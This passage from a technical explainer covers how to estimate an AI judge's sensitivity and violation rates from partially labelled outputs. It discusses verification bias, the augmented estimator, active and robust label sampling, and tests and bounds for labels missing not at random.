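Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags. Among the checked outputs it appears to be 60/62, or 97%. But each of the 2 missed violations stands for 20, so the corrected sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged. It appears to be 42/102, or 41%, but the corrected specificity is 840/900, or 93%.

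Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually send patients who test positive on an exercise stress test for coronary angiography, which determines whether they have heart disease, but they send few who test negative. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983, which applies the disease rate among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same test result. In the judge example, 2 of the 44 checked outputs without a flag are violations, so the method estimates 40 violations among all 880 unflagged outputs, the same answer as weighting.

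*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

Some measures of a judge remain accurate under this kind of checking. The raw data correctly show that half of the flagged outputs are violations, because people decided what to check based only on the flag. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this stops being true when other information about the patient also influences who gets checked. If reviewers also check unflagged outputs that users complained about, the developer has to record the complaints and apply the correction separately to outputs with and without complaints. If the flags of three judges all influence checking, there are eight combinations of flags, and reviewers have to check some outputs from each.

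A related mistake is to check the two groups in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung-scan study in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. The researchers checked 57 of them with angiography and the other 74 with another reference standard. When positive results get the better check, both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A developer would repeat this mistake by having experts review the flagged outputs and a second AI model clear the rest. Weighting cannot correct this error, because the labels differ in quality.

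### Too few missed violations

The corrected sensitivity of 60% depends on 2 outputs. If people happen to find 1 or 3 instead, the estimate changes a great deal.

| Missed violations found | Corrected sensitivity | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 75% | 27% |
| 2 | 60% | 28% |
| 3 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 or more | 43% or less | 14% |

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, reached the same conclusion about medical tests with few false negatives. A correction is possible even if only one person with a negative result gets the definitive test, but it is not necessarily reliable.

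Finding 2 violations in 44 sampled unflagged outputs gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.6% to 15.5% for the violation rate among all unflagged outputs. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 92%, which readers would not know from a report that gave only the 60% estimate.

If the aim is to measure sensitivity, checking every flag is a poor use of reviewers. Checking a random half of the flags would free 60 reviews for unflagged outputs, raising the number of unflagged outputs checked from 44 to 104. The standard error of the sensitivity estimate would fall from roughly 17 percentage points to 11. A moderation team that must check every flag for other reasons would need extra reviews for the unflagged outputs.

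### The augmented estimator

Weighting uses the judge's predictions only to choose which outputs to label. The augmented estimator, which statisticians abbreviate to AIPW, also uses them to fill in the missing labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine it with requests based on a model's uncertainty. For $N$ outputs with predictions $f(X_i)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)\right].$$

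This has the same structure as the debiased training loss in the last section. Suppose the judge predicts 0 for every output in the example pool's confident group and 0.5 for every output in the unsure group. The predictions add up to 100 violations. In the confident group, people find 2 violations that the judge missed, and each adds 20 to the total. In the unsure group, 64 labels are 0.5 above the prediction and 96 are 0.5 below it, so the correction is $(32-48)\times 1.25 = -20$. The estimated total is 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 violations, a rate of 12%.

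As in training, bad predictions make the result noisier but do not bias it. To see how much noise they add, write each term in the sum as

$$Y_i+\left(\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}-1\right)\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

The bracket with $R_i$ depends only on the random draw. Its average is zero and its variance is $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$. The variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{N}+\frac1N\,E\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\big(Y-f(X)\big)^2\right].$$

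The term $\text{Var}(Y)/N$ is the variance that would remain if people labelled every output, and the rest comes from the missing labels. An output adds a lot to the rest if the judge is wrong about it and the rule was unlikely to request a label for it.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, point out that the right variance depends on which rate is being estimated. A developer who wants the violation rate in the traffic that the pool came from needs both parts of the variance. For the rate in these 1,000 outputs alone, only the part due to missing labels counts, and including both makes the interval wider than necessary.

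They also describe a safeguard called power tuning, which multiplies every prediction by a number $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the estimated variance. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the augmented estimator, and $\lambda=0$ gives plain weighting. A judge whose predictions would only add noise gets a $\lambda$ near zero.

### Which requests give the most precise rate

The variance formula makes it possible to compare request rules before collecting any labels. The table compares them for the example pool, with the same predictions of 0 and 0.5 and an average of 200 labels. The last column gives the number of labels a plain random sample, used without predictions, would need for the same precision.

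| Rule | Request probability, confident | Request probability, unsure | Standard error | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.0 points | 120 |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 points | 227 |
| Best split | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.0 points | 261 |

The rule that favours uncertain outputs is the worst of the three. It wastes 80 labels compared with a random sample that ignores the judge. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 40 violations that the judge confidently marks as harmless. Each is an error of 1 that gets a weight of 20 if a person labels it, so together they add 40 × 19 = 760 to the sum that determines the variance from missing labels, while all the outputs the judge is unsure about add 12.5.

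The same formula gives the best split of labels between groups. If $v$ is the average squared error of the predictions for a group, slightly raising its request probability $\pi$ reduces the variance in proportion to $v/\pi^2$. At the best split, this reduction is the same for every group, since otherwise moving labels from one group to another would reduce the variance further. The request probability should therefore be proportional to the square root of $v$. The average squared error is 0.05 in the confident group and 0.25 in the unsure group, so unsure outputs should be about 2.2 times as likely to get a request, compared with 16 times under the original rule.

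Leaving out the square root can cancel the gain from requesting more labels on uncertain outputs. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès take the model's more likely answer as its prediction and request labels with probability proportional to $2\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a violation. Suppose the judge is perfectly calibrated, with $p$ at 5% for confident outputs and 40% for unsure ones. It then predicts "harmless" for everything, and the request probabilities are 0.083 and 0.667. The standard error is 2.4 points, exactly what uniform requests would give with those predictions, because the rule varies the request probabilities too much even though the uncertainty scores are correct.

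Averaging that rule equally with uniform requests lowers the standard error to 2.13 points, which matches the best possible split to two decimals. Zrnic and Candès recommend such mixing because it keeps a mistaken score near zero from producing an enormous weight. Mixing seems to be a good default for both reasons.

### Intervals that look too precise

To get a 95% confidence interval, the developer computes the bracketed term in the estimator for each of the $N$ outputs, divides the standard deviation of these terms by $\sqrt N$ to get a standard error, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. This interval assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which it won't be if it depends on only a handful of heavily weighted errors.

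In the example pool, the original rule finds no violation in the confident group in about 13% of runs. In those runs, the estimate is about 8%, while the true rate is 12%. The data contain no sign of the large errors that people missed, so the computed standard error is only 0.9 points and the interval runs from 6.2% to 9.8%. The estimate appears most precise in the runs where it is badly wrong. Across all runs, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

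Ma and Candès saw a milder version when they estimated how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical change to a protein, is associated with a disordered structure. With small budgets, intervals from both uncertainty-based methods they tested sometimes contained the true value less often than they should. The problem went away at about 500 labels. A higher floor on the request probability protects better. Under the best split in the table, a run has less than a 0.1% chance of finding no confident violation.

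### How many labels the method saves

Zrnic and Candès tested their method on data where they had every label and could hide most of them. One task was to estimate the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election, using a model that predicted each person's answer from their background. The table shows how many fewer labels their method needed for an interval of the same width.

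| Quantity estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

In most of these tasks, using predictions saves more labels than choosing which items to label. If estimating Biden's approval took 1,000 random labels, it would take about 200 with predictions added and about 150 with active requests as well. A developer who finds active requests hard to implement can get most of the benefit by labelling a random sample and using the augmented estimator, a combination known as prediction-powered inference.

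The exception is the link between age and income, where uniform requests made the intervals nearly twice as wide. Estimating error rates is probably more like the other tasks. In the example pool, the best split saves about 14% over uniform requests, assuming the developer already knows how often the judge is wrong in each group.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

These savings also depend on the model being uncertain about the outputs it is likely to get wrong. Zrnic and Candès repeated the election task with a model trained on only 10 people and found that requesting labels based on its uncertainty could do worse than requesting them uniformly at random.

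Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, propose a way to limit the damage. It starts with the uncertainty-based request probabilities $\pi$ and moves them some distance $\rho$ towards the uniform probability $\pi^{\text{unif}}$. Their recommended version is

$$\pi^{(\rho)}\propto \pi^{\,1-\rho}\,(\pi^{\text{unif}})^{\rho},$$

rescaled to keep the budget the same. In the example pool, $\rho=0$ gives the original rule and $\rho=1$ gives uniform requests. At $\rho=0.71$, the ratio of 16 between the groups shrinks to $16^{0.29}\approx 2.2$, which is the best split.

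The developer does not know the best $\rho$, because it depends on errors that people have not yet found. The method estimates those errors from an initial batch of labels. It then assumes the estimates could be off by up to a limited amount, and picks the $\rho$ that gives the smallest variance in the worst case within that limit. With few initial labels, the method requests labels almost uniformly.

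In one simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the scores were far too low in one region and somewhat too high elsewhere. Requesting labels based on those scores gave estimates as precise as 1,213 uniform requests would give, and the robust version gave estimates as precise as 1,491 would. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to request labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation in text. This rule often gave wide intervals, while the robust rule was essentially never worse than uniform requests.

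The method's gains over uniform requests can be small, as the figure of 1,491 shows. Its main value is protection against doing worse than uniform requests. That protection is guaranteed only for large samples, and only if the method finds nearly the right $\rho$.

OPAL, the method of Ma and Candès, handles noisy scores by fitting a smooth curve from the uncertainty score to the request probability. The curve has only a few adjustable parameters, so one odd score cannot receive an extreme probability of its own. OPAL chooses the curve that gives the smallest estimated variance within the budget. When the score doubles, the request probability can rise to much less than double, as the square-root rule requires.

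OPAL was compared with a baseline that mixed requests proportional to uncertainty half and half with uniform ones. On 19,596 chest X-rays, the task was to compare how common an enlarged heart was among patients under and over 40. OPAL did as well as nearly three times as many random labels used without predictions. On a much smaller set of breast cancer images, the classifier missed many cases in the minority group. The baseline did only about as well as the same number of random labels used without predictions, so combining predictions with active requests gave it no advantage. OPAL still improved on random labels, particularly with larger budgets.

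Better scores would have helped OPAL too. In a simulation, OPAL with about 2,000 labels was as precise as 3,500 random labels when it had the true uncertainties, and as precise as 2,750 when it had to estimate them. With the estimated uncertainties, the two simpler methods that used predictions did worse than random labels alone. These figures are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who measured precision against uniform requests that already used predictions. The main experiments did not include robust sampling.

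### Comparisons between groups and rankings

The best rule for requesting labels depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The X-ray study estimated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a condition in two groups. A developer might use one to compare a model's violations in English and Swahili. Ma and Candès show that the rule then has to multiply each output's squared error by a factor that is larger for smaller groups and for groups whose rate is close to 0 or 1. If Swahili makes up 5% of the traffic, its outputs should get far more than 5% of the labels, even if the judge is equally accurate in both languages.

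Measures based on pairs of outputs, such as a judge's AUROC, need a different rule for requesting labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the augmented estimator to such measures. The outputs most worth labelling are those whose labels would change how they compare with other outputs on average, which are not necessarily those where the judge's prediction is furthest off. A pair's weight is the product of its two outputs' weights, so two labelled outputs from the example pool's confident group form a pair with a weight of 20 × 20 = 400. To control these large weights, Wang and colleagues divide by the sum of the pair weights and mix their rule with 30% uniform requests.

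### Combining true labels with cheap preferences

A developer may also be able to choose between an expensive label and a cheap one. Dong and colleagues analyse the case mentioned earlier, in which two AI models rate each post and a person can either establish the true rating or only say which AI rating is closer to it. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), sets three probabilities for each post: $\alpha_1$ for a true label, $\alpha_2$ for a preference alone, and $\alpha_3$ for neither. A true label also reveals the preference, because it can be compared with both AI ratings.

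For an average rating, the estimator corrects itself in two steps. Let $m_3$ be the best prediction from the post and the AI ratings, and $m_2$ the best prediction once the preference is available too. Each post contributes

$$m_3+\frac{R_{\text{pref}}}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}(m_2-m_3)+\frac{R_{\text{true}}}{\alpha_1}(Y-m_2),$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 if the preference is available and $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the true label is.

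The last term shows why preferences cannot replace true labels entirely. As $\alpha_1$ approaches zero, the weight on true labels and the variance both grow without limit. If two models rate a post 2 and 4 and a person says 4 is closer, the true rating is above 3, but it could be 3.5 or 20.

Whether to buy preferences depends on their price relative to true labels. Suppose the true ratings have a variance of 10, the AI ratings explain 6 of it, and the AI ratings and preferences together explain 7. A true label then adds 4 units of information and a preference adds 1. Dong and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are the same for every post, the best plan includes some preferences whenever a true label costs more than 4 times as much as a preference.

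The method helps little with yes-or-no verdicts. If two judges disagree about whether an output is a violation, saying which one is right is the same as giving the true label, and if they agree, a preference between them adds no information.

Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness on a scale from 1 to 25. They estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", using AI ratings from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. PCAL gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. A version that ignored the content of each request also beat the baselines, which suggests that mixing label types itself helped. However, the experiment computed the preferences from the human ratings instead of asking people for them. Real people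 would sometimes pick the wrong rating or skip the comparison, and the experiment did not measure how much this would affect the results.

### Updating the model during collection

Many developers retrain the judge as labels arrive. The predictions and request probabilities then change during collection, and both depend on earlier labels. A valid interval is still possible if each output's calculation uses only what was available before its own label arrived. Zrnic and Candès write the contribution of output $t$ as

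$$\Delta_t=f_t(X_t)+\frac{R_t}{\pi_t(X_t)}\big(Y_t-f_t(X_t)\big),$$

where $f_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the judge and request rule in use at that moment. Suppose outputs of some kind are violations 10% of the time. An early judge might predict 0 and request labels with probability 0.05, and a later one might predict 0.3 and request them with probability 0.5. The expected contribution is $0+0.1=0.1$ in the early case and $0.3+(0.1-0.3)=0.1$ in the later one. Retraining changes how noisy the contributions are, but not their average.

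Each $\Delta_t$ has the same expected value whatever came before, so a central limit theorem for martingales applies, and the developer can compute the usual confidence interval from the average and standard deviation of the $\Delta_t$. The theorem requires that the variance stabilize over time, which it will if the judge gradually stops changing, and that no single term dominate the total.

Retraining can also improve a poor starting model. When Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on data from 10 people and updated it after every 100 new answers, they needed about 30–35% fewer labels than when they requested labels uniformly and kept the original model. The intervals still contained the true value at the intended rate.

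Recomputing all the predictions with the final judge is a mistake. Suppose retraining makes the judge reproduce the example pool's 200 labels exactly, while its other predictions stay at 0 and 0.5. Every correction $Y_i-f(X_i)$ is then zero, so the estimate is the average prediction, $(66+40\times 0.5)/1{,}000=8.6\%$, and the developer can't detect the error from the calculation. A developer who no longer has the earlier predictions can split the data into two halves, train a judge on each, and use each judge to make predictions only for the half it wasn't trained on.

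Budget limits can also violate positivity, because a system that stops requesting labels whenever it has spent too much gives some outputs a request probability of zero. Zrnic and Candès avoid this by applying their budget limit before mixing in the uniform probability, so every output keeps some chance of being labeled.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the stopping point is fixed in advance. If the developer recomputes it every day and stops as soon as the upper end falls below a target, the chance of a wrong conclusion can be well above 5%. Zrnic and Candès describe a sequence of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the developer can stop at any time. Their method requires a known limit on how large a contribution can be. With a floor of 0.05 on the request probability, each $\Delta_t$ lies between −19 and 20. These intervals are wider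 than ordinary ones, and a lower floor makes them wider still.

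## Checking the missing-at-random assumption and bounding its failure

Most of the corrections described so far assume that labels are missing at random (MAR). If code makes every request and people answer all of them, MAR follows from the design. Once people skip items or choose which ones to label, MAR becomes an assumption that the collected labels can't confirm. A developer can test it by gathering labels for items the first round left unlabeled. If that is impossible, the developer can work out how badly MAR would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

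### Why the collected labels are not enough

In the skipping example, two explanations fit the 450 answers for A and 250 for B equally well but imply different things about the 300 skips.

| Explanation | Would prefer A | Response rate if A | Response rate if B | Skips hiding an A | Skips hiding a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping depends on the preference (MNAR) | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50 | 250 |
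| Skipping is unrelated to it (MAR) | 64% | 70% | 70% | 193 | 107 |

Even ten times as many comparisons from the same annotators would not distinguish the MNAR model from the MAR model. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every MNAR model there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. They construct it by keeping everything the fitted MNAR model implies about the observed data, including how often labels are missing. They change only the predictions for the missing labels, so that these match the observed labels of cases with the same recorded values. A good fit is therefore no evidence for an MNAR model over MAR unless there is some independent reason to believe in the model's form.

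Their example is a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home counted as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share who would turn out and vote yes. Many people answered "don't know". Counting every unknown answer against independence gave 69.4%, and counting every one in favour gave 90.4%. Two analyses that assumed MAR gave 88.3% and 89.2%, and an MNAR analysis gave 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues also report nine further models with estimates from about 74% to 89%. Some of these matched the survey counts exactly but filled in the missing answers very differently.

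The MAR assumption worked well here, but nobody could have known that without the vote result. This is also only one survey, and reviewers who skip disturbing content may not behave like undecided voters.

### What a request log can settle

When people answer every request, checking the log against the request rule's code is enough to establish MAR.

The log shows which requests went unanswered, but not why. Suppose the response rate is 70% at every uncertainty score, in every language and for every response length. This pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations in the table, because both predict an overall rate of 70%.

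Robinson and colleagues describe fraud reviewers who find emails asking for payment details easier to judge than emails with phishing links, and who return nothing when they are unsure. If the log includes the text, an analyst can limit comparisons for link emails to other link emails. But reviewers may be least sure about the link emails that are malicious, because the senders tried to make them look normal. The labels would then be MNAR, but the log would look the same as if they were missing at random.

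### Auditing the outputs that nobody requested

The strongest check is an audit sample, meaning labels collected on a random sample of the items that the request rule or the annotators passed over. Its value is easiest to see next to the worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing labels. If a share $p$ of the outputs have labels and a share $\bar y$ of those labels are violations, then

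$$p\,\bar y \;\le\; \text{violation rate} \;\le\; p\,\bar y + (1-p).$$

The lower bound is the violation rate if every unlabelled output is harmless, and the upper bound is the rate if every one is a violation. For the example pool under a strict threshold, this gives the earlier range of 8% to 88%. The width of this range equals the share of outputs that are unlabelled.

Suppose reviewers audit a random 100 of the 800 confident outputs and find 5 violations. The estimated overall rate is $0.2\times 40\% + 0.8\times 5\% = 12\%$. An exact 95% interval for 5 in 100 runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the overall rate between about 9% and 17%. The audit uses half as many labels as the original labelling job and narrows the range from 80 points to about 8.

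The same audit tests the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives confident outputs an average violation probability of 1%, and that average is correct, the chance of finding 5 or more violations in 100 audited outputs is about 0.3%. Even if the audit found no violations, the interval for the confident group would reach 3.6%, so the overall rate could be nearly 11%.

When outputs are selected for labeling by a threshold, the labels are already MAR, and an audit covers the outputs that had no chance of a label. When a person or an agent selects them, an audit also tests MAR, because the developer can compare selected and unselected outputs with similar recorded data. In the earlier trivia example, a system that sent people only the answers the model rejected would send 93 of every 1,000, and 78 of those would be wrong. An audit of 100 random answers from the other 907 would find about 18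 wrong. Scaled to all 907, that is about 163 errors. Adding the 78 gives an overall error rate of about 24%, close to the true 24.5%.

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), a paper on medical records, lists ways to draw such a sample. The researcher can pick it before the study begins, pick it at random from the cases with missing data, or draw it with chosen probabilities that depend only on recorded information. No recorded group may be left out. If an audit omits Swahili because no reviewer was free, the worst-case bounds still apply to the Swahili outputs. A request rule with a uniform floor already includes a small continuous audit, if people answer those requests.

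### Following up skipped items

When people have declined to label an item, an audit can help only if a second request gets an answer. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem since at least 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who had not returned a postal questionnaire.

In the skipping example, the worst-case bounds for the share preferring A are 45% and 75%. The developer draws 60 of the 300 skipped comparisons at random and gives them to a second annotator, or returns them to the first with more time or more pay. If 10 of the 60 answers favour A, then an estimated 50 of the 300 skipped comparisons do, and the overall share is (450 + 50)/1,000, or 50%. Allowing for the small sample, the share in these 1,000 comparisons is between about 47% and 54%, well below the raw figure of 64%.

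For this to work, the 60 must be a random draw, all of them must get an answer, and the second answer must be the one the first annotator would have given.

Full response is the easiest condition to check. If only 48 of the 60 get an answer and 8 favour A, anywhere from none to all of the other 12 could also favour A. The share of A in the follow-up is then between 8/60 and 20/60, and the overall share is between 49% and 55% before allowing for sampling error. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) derive bounds of this kind for experiments in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*. In their survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 people did not complete the second survey. They offered a random 100 of these people $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. The follow-up narrowed the worst-case range for the effect of reading a news article from 3.25 points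 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Coppock and colleagues call the condition on the answers "outcome stability". Asking in a different way, offering extra pay that affects what people say, or waiting a long time can break it. Using a second annotator can too, because annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that annotators' state while working could shift their preferences systematically. It also lists pay and task design among the influences on annotation quality. If the hypothesis is right, doubling the pay for skipped items could change the answers as well as the response rate.

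*Double sampling for informatively missing data* warns that if the second round contacts people in the same way as the first, whatever biased the first round will probably bias the second. Its example of a better design is to follow up electronic records by telephone or a detailed chart review. But larger changes in method make outcome stability harder to defend.

One way to handle this is to include in the follow-up, unmarked, some comparisons that the first annotators did answer. The first annotators favoured A in 64% of those comparisons. If the second annotators favour A in 74% of them, they are applying a different standard, and the 17% they report for skipped items is probably too high. Subtracting 10 points would assume that the standards differ by the same amount on skipped items, but those items may be harder. The follow-up should also keep a "no preference" option, so that extra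 time or money does not lead annotators to report preferences they don't have.

### Testing for MNAR with the recovered labels

Once a follow-up has recovered some of the missing labels, the developer can test directly whether skipping depended on the label's value. In *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022) pool the original and recovered labels and fit a logistic regression that uses the label and the recorded features to predict whether the label was initially missing. Under MAR, the coefficient on the label is zero.

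The example needs no regression software. Among answers for A, 10 were missing at first and 450 were not. Among answers for B, the counts are 50 and 250. The log of the odds ratio is

$$\log\frac{10/450}{50/250} = -2.20,$$

with a standard error of 0.36, so the data reject MAR decisively. Following up only a fifth of the skips does not distort this figure. It multiplies the odds of being missing by 0.2 for both labels, and the 0.2 cancels. Noonan and colleagues prove that this convenience is special to the logistic form. With other forms, the analyst may have to discard some of the original labels to keep the test valid.

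They also show that following up missing cases in a well-chosen region of the data can give a more powerful test than spreading the same effort over all the missing cases. The cases still have to be sampled at random within that region, and the test has to use original labels from the same region. Their designs assume a normally distributed outcome with roughly known parameters, so the designs would need to be adapted for preference labels. A targeted follow-up measures skipping only in the region it covers.

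A nonsignificant test result is weak evidence for MAR. Suppose annotators answer 75% of the time when they prefer A and 65% when they prefer B, and the true split is even. A would then receive 54% of the raw answers. A follow-up of 60 skipped items would yield about 25 for A and 35 for B, which gives a coefficient of −0.48 with a standard error of 0.27. The test would miss this difference more than half the time. Using the follow-up to correct the estimate is safer, whether or not the test result is significant.

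### Assuming a gap when no new labels are available

When a developer can't collect more labels, because the annotators have left or it bought a finished dataset, the remaining option is a sensitivity analysis. The developer assumes a difference between labelled and unlabelled items, computes the answer, and repeats with larger differences until the conclusion changes.

A convenient measure of how far the missing-at-random assumption fails is $\gamma$, the log-odds of preferring A among the answered comparisons minus the log-odds among the skipped ones. In the skipping example, the odds among the answered comparisons are 450/250 = 1.8, so the odds among the skipped ones are $1.8\,e^{-\gamma}$.

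| Assumed gap | Odds ratio | Share preferring A among skips | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAR) | 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 52% | 61% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 57% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 20% | 51% |
| 2.20 | 9 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 8% | 47% |

The finding that most people prefer A holds until the gap reaches 2.20, the same number as in the regression with its sign reversed. At that gap, the odds of answering are nine times as high for people who prefer A. This is easier to judge as a pair of response rates, such as 90% for people who prefer A and 50% for the rest. Whether such a difference is believable depends on the task, and the best guide is a gap measured on similar work, such as an earlier follow-up with the same annotation company. If recorded features explain some of the skipping, the gap should apply within groups of similar items and not to the pool as a whole.

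Instead of varying a gap, an analyst can vary the share of missing labels whose absence depends on the answer. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) derive bounds for this situation in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*. Coppock and colleagues use a simple version for people who don't answer even the follow-up. They assume that a fraction $\delta$ of these people would have given the most extreme answer possible and that the rest resemble those who did answer. For the 12 unanswered comparisons above, $\delta=0.5$ narrows the range from 49–55% to 49.5–52.5%. In their experiment, raising $\delta$ to just 7% was enough for a 90% confidence interval for the estimated effect to include zero.

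Some assumptions narrow the bounds without requiring the developer to specify a number. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) combine two of them in a Bayesian method, one of which is the direction of the bias. If the developer is confident that people skip more often when they prefer B, the raw 64% becomes an upper limit and the range shrinks from 45–75% to 45–64%.

The second is an instrument, which affects whether people answer but not what they prefer. A reminder sent for randomly chosen comparisons could serve as one. If another 1,000 comparisons were randomly assigned a reminder and received 475 answers for A, 400 for B and 125 skips, their worst-case bounds would be 47.5% and 60%. Since the reminder does not change preferences, these bounds also apply to the comparisons without reminders, apart from sampling error. Adding the direction assumption lowers the upper limit to 475/875, or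 54%.

For a reward model, the thing to vary is the offset that skipping adds to the training labels. If annotators may answer more readily when the longer response wins, the developer can train on

$$P(\text{longer response wins} \mid \text{answered}) = \sigma(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} + \kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the log of the ratio between the two response rates. With $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary training. In the skipping example, $\kappa=0.59$ removes the false reward for length. Training with two or three values of $\kappa$ shows whether the ranking of important responses depends on it.

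### Tests that need no new labels

Machine-learning researchers have also proposed tests that use only the collected labels and the features of the unlabelled items. These tests do not contradict Molenberghs and colleagues, because they add assumptions about how labels go missing, and their results depend on those assumptions being correct.

*Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the chance of a missing label depends only on the item's class. In a set of skin images, for example, labelled and unlabelled moles would then look alike, so the method can estimate how many moles went unlabelled from the share of mole-like images among the unlabelled ones. It estimates a labelling probability for each class and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether these probabilities are all equal.

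Sportisse and colleagues tried the test on 10,015 images of skin conditions, 71% of them ordinary moles. To imitate a doctor who wants equal numbers of each condition, they kept the labels of 70 images from each of seven classes. In all ten runs, the test rejected the hypothesis that every class was equally likely to be labelled, with p-values below 0.0001. When they removed labels completely at random instead, the average p-value was 0.68. In the simulation with equal numbers per class, correcting for the estimated labelling probabilities raised a classifier's accuracy from about 58% to 66%, but that simulation satisfied the method's key assumption by construction. They call the test a heuristic because they proved its statistical behaviour only for a classifier whose parameters stay fixed.

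The larger problem for requested labels is that the test compares MCAR with one kind of MNAR and leaves out MAR, which an uncertainty-based rule produces. In the example pool, the original request rule produces MAR labels. If the group is the only feature, the test statistic on the average counts is about 185, and anything above 3.84 rejects MCAR at the 5% level. Rejecting MCAR is correct, but the MNAR model the test fits instead is badly wrong. The true violation rate is 12%, but the best fit has people labelling every violation and puts the rate at 6.6%, while a fit that is nearly as good puts it at 87%.

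Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, discuss models in which missingness can depend on an item's ambiguity or class. If annotators tend to skip ambiguous items, the skips help locate the boundary between classes. In theory, a classifier that uses this information can beat one trained on complete labels. The gain requires a correct model of why labels are missing. It doesn't carry over to requests that a machine makes from its own uncertainty, because those show only where the current model is uncertain, which the developer already knows.

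### Signs of trouble among annotators

Comparing annotators can reveal label-dependent skipping before anyone pays for a follow-up. The simplest method requires a queue that assigns items at random. Suppose three annotators each receive 1,000 comparisons from the same pool.

| Annotator | Answered | Share of answers for A | Worst-case range for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 51% | 48–53% |
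| Second | 75% | 57% | 42.5–67.5% |
| Third | 55% | 73% | 40–85% |

The share for A rises as the response rate falls, which is a warning sign, although different skip rates alone would be harmless. If all three annotators have the same preferences, the first annotator's nearly complete record puts the true share close to 50%, and the other two are skipping comparisons in which they would have chosen B. But the third annotator's higher share might instead reflect a stronger preference for A.

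Giving two annotators the same items helps separate these explanations. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) proves that MAR has testable consequences when at least two variables have missing values, but not when only one does. Two annotators' labels on the same items are two such variables. MAR implies that, among items with the same recorded features, one annotator's answers should not depend on whether the other skipped the item.

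Suppose the annotator who skipped 300 of 1,000 comparisons has a colleague who answers all 1,000 and would agree with the annotator on 90% of them. The colleague prefers A in 61% of the comparisons the annotator answered and 23% of those the annotator skipped. If topic, length and other recorded features don't explain the difference, the labels are not missing at random. A difference in taste alone would not produce this pattern, because both percentages come from the colleague.

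Developers often choose which items get a second label based on what the first annotator did, for example every skipped item but only a tenth of the others. An unweighted comparison can then mislead. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) shows that a test is still possible in some of these cases if the analyst weights by the probability of observing the second label. Developers need to log that probability, and it must be above zero for answered items as well as skipped ones.

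Passing the test does not prove MAR. The colleague's answers can show that an annotator avoids certain kinds of comparison, but not that the annotator skips because of a reaction the colleague doesn't share. Nabi and Bhattacharya note that it is often impossible to test the assumption that a value has no influence on its own missingness. The near-ties described earlier are an example. If two people's momentary feelings about a pair are independent, one person's answers give no information about the feeling that made the other skip.
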